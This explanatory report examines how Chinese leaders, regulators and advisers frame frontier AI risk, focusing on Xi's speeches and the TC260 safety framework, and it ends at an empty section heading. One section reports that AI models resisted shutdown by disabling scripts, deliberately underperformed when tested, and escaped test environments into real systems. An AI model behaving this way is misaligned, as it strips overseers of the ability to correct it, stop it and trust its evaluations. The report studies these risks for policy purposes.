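# How China frames frontier AI risk and the AI race with the United States

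## Who speaks for China on AI, and how much weight does each voice carry?

China and the United States build most of the world's strongest AI systems. Leaders, regulators and scientists in both countries have warned that these systems could do serious harm, and both governments treat leadership in AI as a national interest. Chinese accounts of the danger and the rivalry partly overlap with American and European ones. The differences are often in framing: which problem is named, who is held responsible for it and which remedy is presented as natural. The speaker also matters, because "China says" can refer to a decision of the Communist Party's Central Committee or to a professor's newspaper column.

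*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds people in that work, though since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run and modify it. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi among the Chinese open-weight models that American companies are adopting. *Export controls* are government limits on selling technology abroad, here mainly US limits on selling China advanced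 AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

### The order of authority

Chinese texts on AI fall into a rough ranking.

| Who speaks | Typical texts | What the text settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Party leadership | Plenum decisions, Politburo readouts, Xi Jinping's speeches | The direction for every ministry, usually without detail |
| Domestic ministries and the internet regulator | Regulations, registration rules, public warnings | What companies must do, within one agency's remit |
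| Foreign Ministry | Statements and diplomatic initiatives | China's stated position abroad |
| TC260, the standards committee | Frameworks and technical standards | Guidance that regulators can later make binding |
| State-affiliated think tanks | Reports, model tests, commentary | Nothing directly |
| University advisers | Essays, open letters, draft laws | Nothing directly |
| Companies | Pledges, model documentation | Their own conduct, if they keep to it |
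| Independent groups | Newsletters, briefings, risk studies | Nothing directly |

Party documents come first because the rest of the state works from them. A plenum, a meeting of the Party leadership held once or twice a year, sets the overall direction. *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk by Ng, ranks plenum documents among the most authoritative signs of the leadership's thinking. The documents are also vague. The Third Plenum of July 2024 adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) points out that the decision did not name the risks this system should address. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A later op-ed in the *People's Daily*, by a senior official from Jiangsu Province, added "frontier safety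 technology".

No leader below Xi has sole charge of AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which maps the Chinese and U.S. bureaucracies, describes Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, as overseeing information control and security, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang as overseeing economic planning and technology policy. It finds no Chinese body that both specializes in evaluating frontier models and has authority across the ministries concerned.

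The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, is the most important agency for a company that wants to launch a chatbot. It clears AI models and also polices online speech. It has led the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and developers must register their models and submit a safety self-assessment. Observers disagree about which body oversees the CAC. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, puts it directly under the Party's Propaganda Department, while Asia Society puts it under the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The confusion is understandable because Zhuang Rongwen heads the CAC, runs the commission's general office and is a deputy head of the Propaganda Department.

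The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans investment and computing infrastructure, and the police, the intelligence service and the military each have a stake. Foreigners hear mostly from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its statements are official positions, but Asia Society judges that it lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct any of these bodies, and that it depends heavily on outside experts. A diplomat's assurance about what Chinese developers will do therefore carries much less weight than the same statement in a regulation from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

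TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC and issues the AI Safety Governance Framework, a nonbinding catalog of risks and countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, liken it to the US standards agency's voluntary risk framework, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. The committee also brings together scientists and security officials. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, when the committee created an AI safety working group in March 2026, Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, became its chair. His vice-chairs came from the national cyber emergency center, an MIIT think tank, a research institute of the police ministry and a security evaluation center. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026)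 reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organizations attended the group's May meeting, which had 16 proposed national standards on the agenda.

MIIT's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests models as well as writing reports. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), another think tank that foreign readers often encounter, has ties to the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Those ties probably win its researchers a hearing inside the ministry, but they do not make a CICIR article a statement of the ministry's view. The ministry can publish for itself, as it did in March 2026 with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" on the hazards of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. Think tanks also disagree with one another. In late 2025, an expert at what Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* calls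 "a leading national security think tank" warned that humans could lose control of AI. Soon afterwards, *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control from AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term.

Chinese companies often speak through state-guided bodies. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, made a joint safety pledge through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). A former MIIT vice minister chairs the alliance's strategic committee, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*.

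Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, has the lowest formal standing in the ranking but more reach than that would suggest. It wrote a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, and in October 2026 its staff briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco on China's approach. According to Maxwell, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same. Concordia AI can report what Chinese experts think about that, but it cannot commit the Chinese government to anything.

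### How an adviser's idea becomes policy

Academics are one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach Chinese officials, and the principle of human control over AI is probably the best example. A few Chinese scientists were worrying about catastrophic risks by the late 2010s. In 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, published ethical norms requiring that AI always remain under human control. Chinese scientists signed international statements on extreme risk in 2023, and China joined the declaration of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain that November. In February 2024 TC260 advised developers in a technical document to watch for deception, self-replication and help with weapons. The Third Plenum set its goal that July, and TC260 published the first edition of its framework in September. In April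 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, according to the official readout.

That order of events is consistent with the advisers having influenced the leadership, but doesn't prove it. The leadership could have reached the same view through its own security services, or by watching London and Washington. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their study, say only that the advisers "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking.

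Ideas can also be dropped before they reach a standard or a law. Ng notes that when TC260 began turning its February 2024 document into a national standard, the first draft, in May, no longer specified the long-term risks. The first framework did produce standards that have taken effect, but the ones Sheehan and Singer mention concern labels on AI-generated content, not loss of control. Two groups of legal scholars have spent years drafting a general AI law with provisions on extreme risks, but in spring 2026 Concordia AI still could not say whether or when the state would pass one. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that much of the academic debate seems to have limited influence on policymaking.

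An adviser's essay is a proposal that officials can adopt, ignore, or let circulate abroad without committing to it. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and the Foreign Ministry draws on his institute at Tsinghua, so his writing can hint at where policy might go. His proposals become government positions if a ministry or the Party includes them in its own documents.

### CnAISDA, the counterpart to foreign safety institutes

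In February 2025 this circle of advisers gained an institution, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its origins go back to Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. China had none. Chinese panelists at a Beijing conference in June 2024 were receptive to creating one, and over the following months several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing for the role, while websites went up claiming to represent a Chinese institute. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department convened an international network of institutes whose ten founding members did not include China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) concludes that China was absent at least partly because it lacked an institute, but leaves open whether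 the organizers had wanted China out or Chinese bureaucracy had been slow.

CnAISDA made its debut three months later, beside the AI summit in Paris. It is a coalition of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
- Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
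- CAICT and a second MIIT think tank, the China Center for Information Industry Development

This design meant the government did not have to choose among the rival bidders. CnAISDA launched without an announced director. Its address and telephone number are Tsinghua's, and most of its standing comes from three people associated with that university: Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Fu, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been its main public spokesperson, although its website did not mention her in mid-2025. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Fu wrote that the network had government support, and an NDRC official has publicly confirmed this, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. It remains unclear which ministry sponsors the network.

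The network mainly represents China in conversations with foreign institutes. In July 2026, for example, it held a closed-door session in Shanghai on testing and standards, attended by more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's progress on automated evaluation of frontier models there. The Institute for AI International Governance's account of the session, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), describes the network as "Representing China".

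CnAISDA differs from its British and American counterparts mainly in capacity. The British institute began with about £50 million a year and has had more than 100 full-time staff, while CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget in 2025. The American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. CnAISDA does no testing itself. Several of its members do, but Asia Society sees no sign that they work as closely with Chinese developers as CAISI does with American ones. The difference in legal power is much smaller. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, it cannot block a release, and in June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations.

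Export controls are another obstacle to dialogue. In March 2025 the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organizations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Conversation remains legal, but on a subject this technical it is unclear when a conversation becomes a technology transfer.

### One word for safety and security

CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name, literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", puts development first. The Chinese word for "safety" here is *anquan* (安全), which also means "security", as in the standard terms for national security and cybersecurity. It covers both preventing accidents and protecting against enemies and threats to the state.

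Translated as "AI *safety* supervision", the Third Plenum's goal suggests inspectors who check whether a model fails, deceives its users or slips out of control, while "AI *security* supervision" suggests an authority that protects the state against hostile uses of AI, data leaks and subversive content. The context does not settle which meaning is intended, since the goal appears alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, and the official study materials, which Xi co-edited, class it under both public safety and national security. A Chinese official can carry out the instruction without choosing between the two meanings.

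Translators render *anquan* as either "safety" or "security", and they are not consistent. The English text of CnAISDA's own launch document calls on governments to improve "AI safety, controllability, and reliability" in one sentence and calls for "AI security research networks" in the next, where the Chinese has *anquan* both times. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding avoids the choice by writing "safety/security", as in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The stock official phrase *anquan kekong* (安全可控), "secure and controllable", covers both human control of AI systems and national control of the technology. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes, in English, a Foreign Ministry spokesman who used a close variant in September 2026, speaking of "the bottom line of security" and of AI that is "safe, reliable and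 controllable" in a single sentence.

The ambiguity of *anquan* contributes to a dispute. Singer has read the companies' pledge of December 2024 as evidence that Chinese and Western developers broadly agree on guarding against catastrophic risks. China Media Project replies that this convergence is partly imagined. It points to CAC standards from March 2025, also labelled "AI safety", which list 31 main risks with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Ten of the 17 companies behind the pledge contributed to those standards. The two sides partly agree, since Sheehan and Singer also say that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. They still disagree about how much the newer concerns count, which has to be judged from the risks each document lists because the word *anquan* alone doesn't settle it.

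### How far the sources can be trusted

China's public debate about AI takes place under censorship. University presidents are generally Party officials, and research priorities stay in line with national goals. A Chinese scholar who thought the Party's use of AI was the main danger would struggle to publish that argument in China, so its absence from Chinese journals is weak evidence that nobody believes it.

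Some texts are mainly for foreigners. In its first months CnAISDA had a website only in English, and Fu Ying presented the network in an English-language column for the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. The audience for other documents is less clear, and Sheehan and Singer's analysis of the 2025 edition of the TC260 framework is a useful model for identifying it. The framework came with an official English translation and briefly mentioned Chinese diplomacy. But TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the previous edition had led to domestic standards. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main audience was Chinese agencies and developers.

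Readers who don't know Chinese also depend on what others choose to translate. Ding's newsletter is one of the main sources of these translations, and its readers help choose the texts. They picked the subject of *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, for example. This way of choosing favors topics that already interest foreigners.

The pool of observers is also small. Much English-language analysis relies on Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, which ran five issues between September 10 and October 29, 2026, on topics from new safety rules to talks with Washington. Asia Society cites both Concordia AI and the Carnegie Endowment study by Singer and colleagues. The AI Frontiers article has the same authors as that study, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) also cites the study. Several reports that agree about CnAISDA may therefore rest on one set of interviews.

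The observers also take part in what they describe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Singer and Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng among its contributors. Singer convenes Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts, and Concordia AI co-hosted one such workshop with Carnegie and Tsinghua in Munich in early 2026. This gives them access that few outsiders have, but it also means they spend much of their time with the Chinese experts who worry most about catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues describe this group as a minority in Chinese AI policy.

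## What have China's leaders said about the dangers of advanced AI?

Xi Jinping now uses some of the vocabulary of the Chinese experts who worry most about catastrophic risk. In July 2026 he told an international audience in Shanghai that governments had to keep improving their measures against "loss of control". His first major statement on governing AI, in October 2023, included the rule that people must stay in control but did not contain the phrase "loss of control". China's leaders made only a few statements in between, most of them short, and much of the evidence about what they think comes from small changes in wording.

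### From "unpredictable risks" to a "gray rhino"

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The preamble to the ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) mentions "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and ties the governance of AI to "the future of humanity". The fifth of the initiative's eleven proposals lists human control among developers' duties, along with explainability and accurate data. The more specific dangers come from people and governments: terrorists and organized criminals who misuse AI, the use of AI to spread disinformation or meddle in other countries' affairs, and "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from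 developing AI.

The human-control rule first appeared in the science ministry's ethical norms, two years before Xi's initiative. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, argues that the initiative turned it into a principle backed by the top leadership. Leaders had said for years that AI should be safe, reliable and "controllable", but Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. "Under human control" is harder to read that way because it concerns the relationship between people and machines.

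The Third Plenum's clause on AI safety, from July 2024, names no risks. Sheehan points out that it appears in the national security part of the document, under "public security governance", after food and drug safety and biosafety. A separate section covers content produced by generative AI, so he reasonably concludes that this clause isn't about censorship. Its placement suggests that the leadership had large-scale accidents or attacks in mind, though not which ones. According to Ng, the official study materials ask for forward-looking prevention and for keeping risks as small as possible, which is general enough to apply equally well to an epidemic, a chemical spill or a runaway AI system.

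Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, whom Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes as one of China's top seven officials, discussed AI risk at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 21, 2025, when he answered a question after his address. According to the official summary, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), he compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver will not dare to accelerate without being sure of the brakes. He then warned that "disorderly competition" among countries would become a "gray rhino", a term for a large and obvious danger that people neglect. Geopolitechs (2025) gives the phrase as "uncontrolled competition", which sounds closer to Western warnings about an AI arms race.

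In either translation, Ding's gray rhino is rivalry between countries, and he did not discuss how an AI system might itself behave. He said that China would not engage in "excessive international competition" and was confident in its own regulation, so his warning was mainly for other countries. He wanted the United Nations to play a central role and said its experience in nuclear safety and biosecurity would be useful, but he did not claim that AI could do as much damage as nuclear or biological threats.

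On April 25, 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since October 2018. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) is the state news agency's summary, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with an unprecedented opportunity. That warning and a call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response take up one paragraph near the end. Most of the summary concerns chips, software, data, talent and the need to "win superiority" in AI. Xi also called for an "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) hardware and software base, meaning one that does not rely on foreign suppliers.

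### The phrase that the official summary left out

Politburo summaries can also omit details. On January 30, 2026, Xi led a study session on "future industries", the emerging sectors that China wants to build up. In the official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), he told officials to "guard against related risks". The Party journal *Qiushi* later printed the speech as Xi's *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026), or "Forward-looking planning and development of future industries". In that version, he asked officials to prepare for "technology out of control" (技术失控), breaches of ethics and misuse of data, and called for the same monitoring, early warning and emergency response as in April 2025.

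Unless the journal's editors added the phrase later, the official summary had replaced a specific warning with a bland one. Only a summary of the April 2025 session is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Xi mentioned loss of control there too. Some of the apparent change in his thinking in 2026 may therefore reflect what the Party chose to publish.

### The keynote of July 2026

In July 2026 Xi returned to AI twice within ten days. The first time was on July 8, at a meeting of the country's scientists in the Great Hall of the People, covered in Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026). He warned there of an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", which Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interpreted as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". One phrase is weak evidence for that shift, especially since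 Trivium itself found the speech mostly upbeat.

The second speech is much better evidence. Xi gave it on July 17 when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in-person appearance there since the event began in 2018 (Ma, 2026, *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*). Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) calls the speech his most extensive statement on AI to date. The government released the full text in Chinese and English, so readers don't have to rely on a summary.

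Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, began with four questions, including how people should get along with machines that think and how to ensure security once algorithms take part in decisions. Trivium China (2026) wrote that he "leaned unusually hard into the risks". Xi then said countries should keep innovation open, make AI "secure and controllable", protect cultural diversity, and build a system of global governance with help for developing countries.

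In the first half of his second point, Xi called AI a "trusted tool" and asked governments to take its "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险) seriously. The Chinese words suggest risks that arise inside the technology and risks that follow from it, though Xi did not define either. He listed laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain under human control. His audience was international, but the list is also an instruction to Chinese ministries, which had heard most of it in April 2025. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects it to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release.

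Xi also asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to oppose placing one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but he fairly clearly meant the United States. Ma relates the remark to export controls and corporate blacklists, and Hürriyet Daily News (2026) connects it with US limits on selling advanced chips to China.

Xi was complaining about governments that cite security as a reason to withhold technology from others. He can't have meant that AI has nothing to do with national security, since the Third Plenum had put AI safety in the national security part of its decision. China may find the complaint harder to press now that it has new AI export controls of its own, which Concordia AI was explaining to its readers by late October 2026.

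Combining the two halves into one point is diplomatically useful to China, because a government that endorses the whole point also endorses China's case against the chip controls. Most governments would agree that people should control AI and that somebody should watch for accidents. Xi used the words "at the same time" (同时) to attach American restrictions to that idea, as if they were another threat to everyone's safety.

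### The horse that must run fast and steadily

Later in the speech, Xi compared AI to a *qianlima* (千里马), a horse in Chinese tradition that can run a thousand li, about 500 kilometers, in a day. He said China's laws and ethical principles should ensure that it runs both fast and steadily. A few days later, a Xinhua commentary (2026) repeated the image with the verb 驾驭, to drive or ride, which implies that a person controls the horse.

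The horse metaphor and Ding's car metaphor both present safety measures as a way to go faster with confidence, and neither includes the option of not developing AI. This fits a long-standing Party saying, which Sheehan quotes, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Anyone who wanted China to pause its strongest models would have to argue against that saying as well as against the companies.

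The official English translation sounds slightly more cautious than the Chinese original. In Chinese, the sentence leading up to the horse metaphor gives development and *anquan* equal weight (发展和安全并重). In the English version, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

Near the end of the speech, the translation errs in the other direction. In the Chinese, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. The English includes both the speed and the measures but drops the link between them. That link is probably the most interesting idea in the speech, because it commits Xi, at least in words, to precautions that grow with the technology. In the same sentence he also calls for precision in how far regulation should go, so he isn't endorsing unlimited regulation.

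### Which dangers leaders name

The 2023 initiative and the 2026 keynote are the best pair to compare because both are complete texts written for foreign and domestic audiences.

| Subject | October 2023 initiative | July 2026 keynote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control | A duty of developers | A general rule, plus measures to "forestall loss of control" |
| Managing risk | Testing and assessment by level of risk | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
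| Misuse | By terrorists, extremists and organized criminals | "Abuses and malicious use", with no culprits named |
| Disinformation and political interference | Opposed | Absent |
| Military AI | Countries should be prudent | Absent |
| Privacy and discrimination | Both covered | Absent |
| Restrictions between countries | Opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" | Opposes "overstretching" national security |
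| Unequal access | Countries should bridge the gap | The same, with a warning of "new historical injustice" |
| Loss of cultural diversity | Absent | One of the four main points |

The later text, Xi's biggest speech on AI, is more specific about loss of control but less specific about almost everything else, partly because a speech has less room than a list of principles. Still, anyone who describes China's leaders as steadily more worried about AI in general has to explain why the speech omits terrorists, disinformation and weapons, which the earlier list included.

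Neither text mentions human extinction, AI systems that deceive their testers or engineered pathogens, and neither uses the terms AGI or superintelligence. Nor do Ding's answer in Davos or the Politburo summary. Xi's phrase "thinking machines" comes closest to those terms. In the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, which asked the UN to circulate the initiative, China listed agenda items that included the treaty banning biological weapons. The initiative itself does not mention these weapons, so the listing proves little.

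These omissions are weaker evidence of indifference than they would be in a technical document. Party leaders leave such details to bodies like TC260, which had already listed deception and help with weapons as AI risks in February 2024.

### Growing concern or standard language?

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" in the keynote. She writes in DigiChina's forum that leaders used to mention safety at the end of their remarks or in a brief list with other topics. In July 2026 it was the second of Xi's four points, and he returned to it in his conclusion. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, adds in the same forum that the keynote contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. Chinese leaders repeat approved phrases so closely that a new one is worth noticing.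 Lu argues that Beijing could treat the dangers of the most capable models as remote while Chinese models lagged, but no longer can because Chinese models are approaching the frontier.

The repetition also supports the more skeptical reading. Xi applied the terms monitoring, early warning and emergency response to AI in April 2025, to all future industries in January 2026 and to AI again in July. The Third Plenum used similar terms for biosafety. Because this language isn't specific to AI, it is weak evidence of what Xi thinks is special about the technology. Arcesati herself doubts that the leadership is worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want. She points to an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the keynote, which seems to define human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power.

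A third possibility is that Xi was speaking mostly to influence foreign audiences. Lu thinks that China wants credibility as a global leader on AI and needs to address concerns that foreign scientists and governments share. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. The January speech fits poorly with a purely diplomatic explanation, because Xi warned the Politburo of technology out of control, and *Qiushi* printed the warning for Party officials, before he said anything similar to foreigners in Shanghai. But he was talking about technology in general, as the skeptics would expect.

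The first two readings can be reconciled. The Party uses standard language to assign its ministries work on a concern, and a government can use the same formula for epidemics and AI because it takes both seriously. Judging by the texts alone, AI safety has probably risen on the leadership's agenda since 2023, and loss of control is probably now part of that agenda. The texts don't show that Xi expects a catastrophe or would slow AI development at all to avoid one. Lu notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models and concentrates on their applications. Any change may appear next in regulation. Concordia AI reports that in September 2026 China's AI regulator flagged both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology.

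## Which risks do China's regulators and standards bodies put first?

China's regulators warn about many more dangers than their binding rules address. Their guidance now covers AI systems that deceive testers, resist shutdown or break into other people's computers, but the binding rules are mostly about content, with political content as the first priority. This gap has narrowed a little since May 2026, when three agencies issued a policy on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

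### Three editions of one framework

TC260 has published its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. It released the first edition on September 9, 2024, to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The national cyber emergency center convened the drafters of the second edition, and Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in its acknowledgments. The third edition followed on September 14, 2026. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists a cyberspace research academy and the CAC's data and technology center among the drafters. According to a Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, 26 institutes, universities and companies took part.

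None of the framework's editions is binding. In a state television interview carried in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the third as a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company's conduct. He said companies that follow the guidance would gain their users' trust. The framework probably has more effect through the standards that come out of it. TC260 drafted a plan for those standards within four months of the first edition. Ten days after the second, it invited organizations to help write a formal standard on grading risks.

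TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks by where they come from:

- *Inherent* risks are flaws in models, algorithms, data, chips and software.
- *Application* risks arise when people use or misuse AI, or when an AI agent or robot acts on its instructions badly.
- *Derivative* risks are the effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

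Geopolitechs finds all three classes in the first edition, but Wen says that it concentrated on the first two and that the second edition added derivative risks such as those to employment and ethics.

TC260's list of risks inherent in AI includes software bugs, unreliable chips and "individual countries" that use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. Calling a trade restriction a flaw inherent in AI is less odd in Chinese than in English, because the word *anquan* covers both security of supply and safety from malfunctions.

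The remedies have become more practical with each edition. Geopolitechs compares the first to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures covering a system's whole life. For example, a company should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version during development, check outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment, and keep logs and watermark the output during operation. The third edition adds an appendix on managing agents, whose rules OhmyNews compares to personnel management. Each agent receives an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its riskiest actions, and its operator withdraws its credentials when it is taken out of service.

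TC260 also wants precautions to match the level of risk. Since 2025 it has graded risk by three factors: how a system is used, how intelligent it is and how many people or systems it reaches. The third edition has five grades, according to OhmyNews, and leaves the details to rules for each industry. This approach suits hospitals and power companies but may suit frontier developers less well, because two of the three factors concern deployment and a model can misbehave in a laboratory before it has any users.

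Li Yangchun, of the research academy that helped draft the third edition, described three layers of testing in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would carry out spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data center, admitted that important parts of this system do not exist yet and that China still needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of models' safety guardrails.

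### Loss of control in the three editions

The framework's treatment of loss of control has changed more than most of its other parts. In the table, the wording of the first two editions comes from Sheehan and Singer and from a Reuters report in Digi24's *Cum se pregătește China pentru riscul ca inteligența artificială să scape*, and the wording of the third comes from TC260's text.

| Edition | What TC260 describes | What is new |
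| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, competing with people for control | The scenario appears explicitly |
| 2025 | A sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence comes before AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power | A principle of preventing loss of control; people keep the final decision at critical stages; circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations |
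| 2026 | Models have reportedly resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities from testers and broken into outside systems; AI may be starting to improve itself | Examples from industry reports; agents as a priority; an appendix on managing them |

In 2024 TC260 said only that the scenario could not be ruled out, but by 2026 it was describing behavior that had already occurred. A box in the third edition, which cites industry reports, describes models that rewrote or disabled their shutdown scripts, models that deliberately did worse once they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last case closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Digi24 reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got around a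 secure test environment at Britain's AI safety institute in August.

TC260 lists deception and resistance to shutdown under model safety, alongside hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. Developers can therefore treat them as defects to test for and fix. In the preface, TC260 raises a more speculative worry. It writes that AI is showing signs of improving itself recursively, and that whether the technology will then develop faster than people can foresee or control "needs attention and vigilance".

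The number of pages given to each subject is a rough guide to priorities. In the Chinese text, the appendix on agents takes up nine of the 48 pages. The whole class of derivative risks gets about two pages, and the technical countermeasures for it get about one. TC260 is evidently most comfortable with identities, permissions, logs and isolation, the parts of the problem that resemble cybersecurity, its original subject. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a separate 90-page TC260 report on agents that has the same emphasis. Its 11 threats are mostly near-term ones, such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, though some of the countermeasures limit how much autonomy an agent may have.

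Chinese experts disagree about how much weight to give the risk of humans losing control of AI. China Daily quotes Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who called the aim of keeping technology under human control, in the framework's second edition, a "major leap". He made the argument in a commentary on the CAC's website, which listed humanity's long-term survival among the things the framework protects. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also thought the second edition had brought existential risk into policy. The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control from AGI as a medium-to-low priority did not reject the risk, but thought it was unlikely to arise soon.

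A ranking that depends on near-term likelihood will put a rare disaster below a common but far less harmful problem. The study also predates the incidents of summer 2026. Those incidents did not involve AGI, so they don't refute the ranking, but they make it harder to treat every form of lost control as remote. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts took a graver view in a report from about the same time as the study, written for the World Internet Conference, a forum that the CAC organizes. They warned of risks to "even human survival", as Concordia AI reported.

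TC260 has not settled the question. The third edition calls for active research into "consensus norms" for catastrophic AI risks, so it does not yet contain such norms. The same paragraph describes innovation and development as the "first priority" (第一要务) and risk prevention as the starting point and purpose of governance, so it can be quoted in support of either faster growth or more caution.

### Weapons, cyberattacks, open models and jobs

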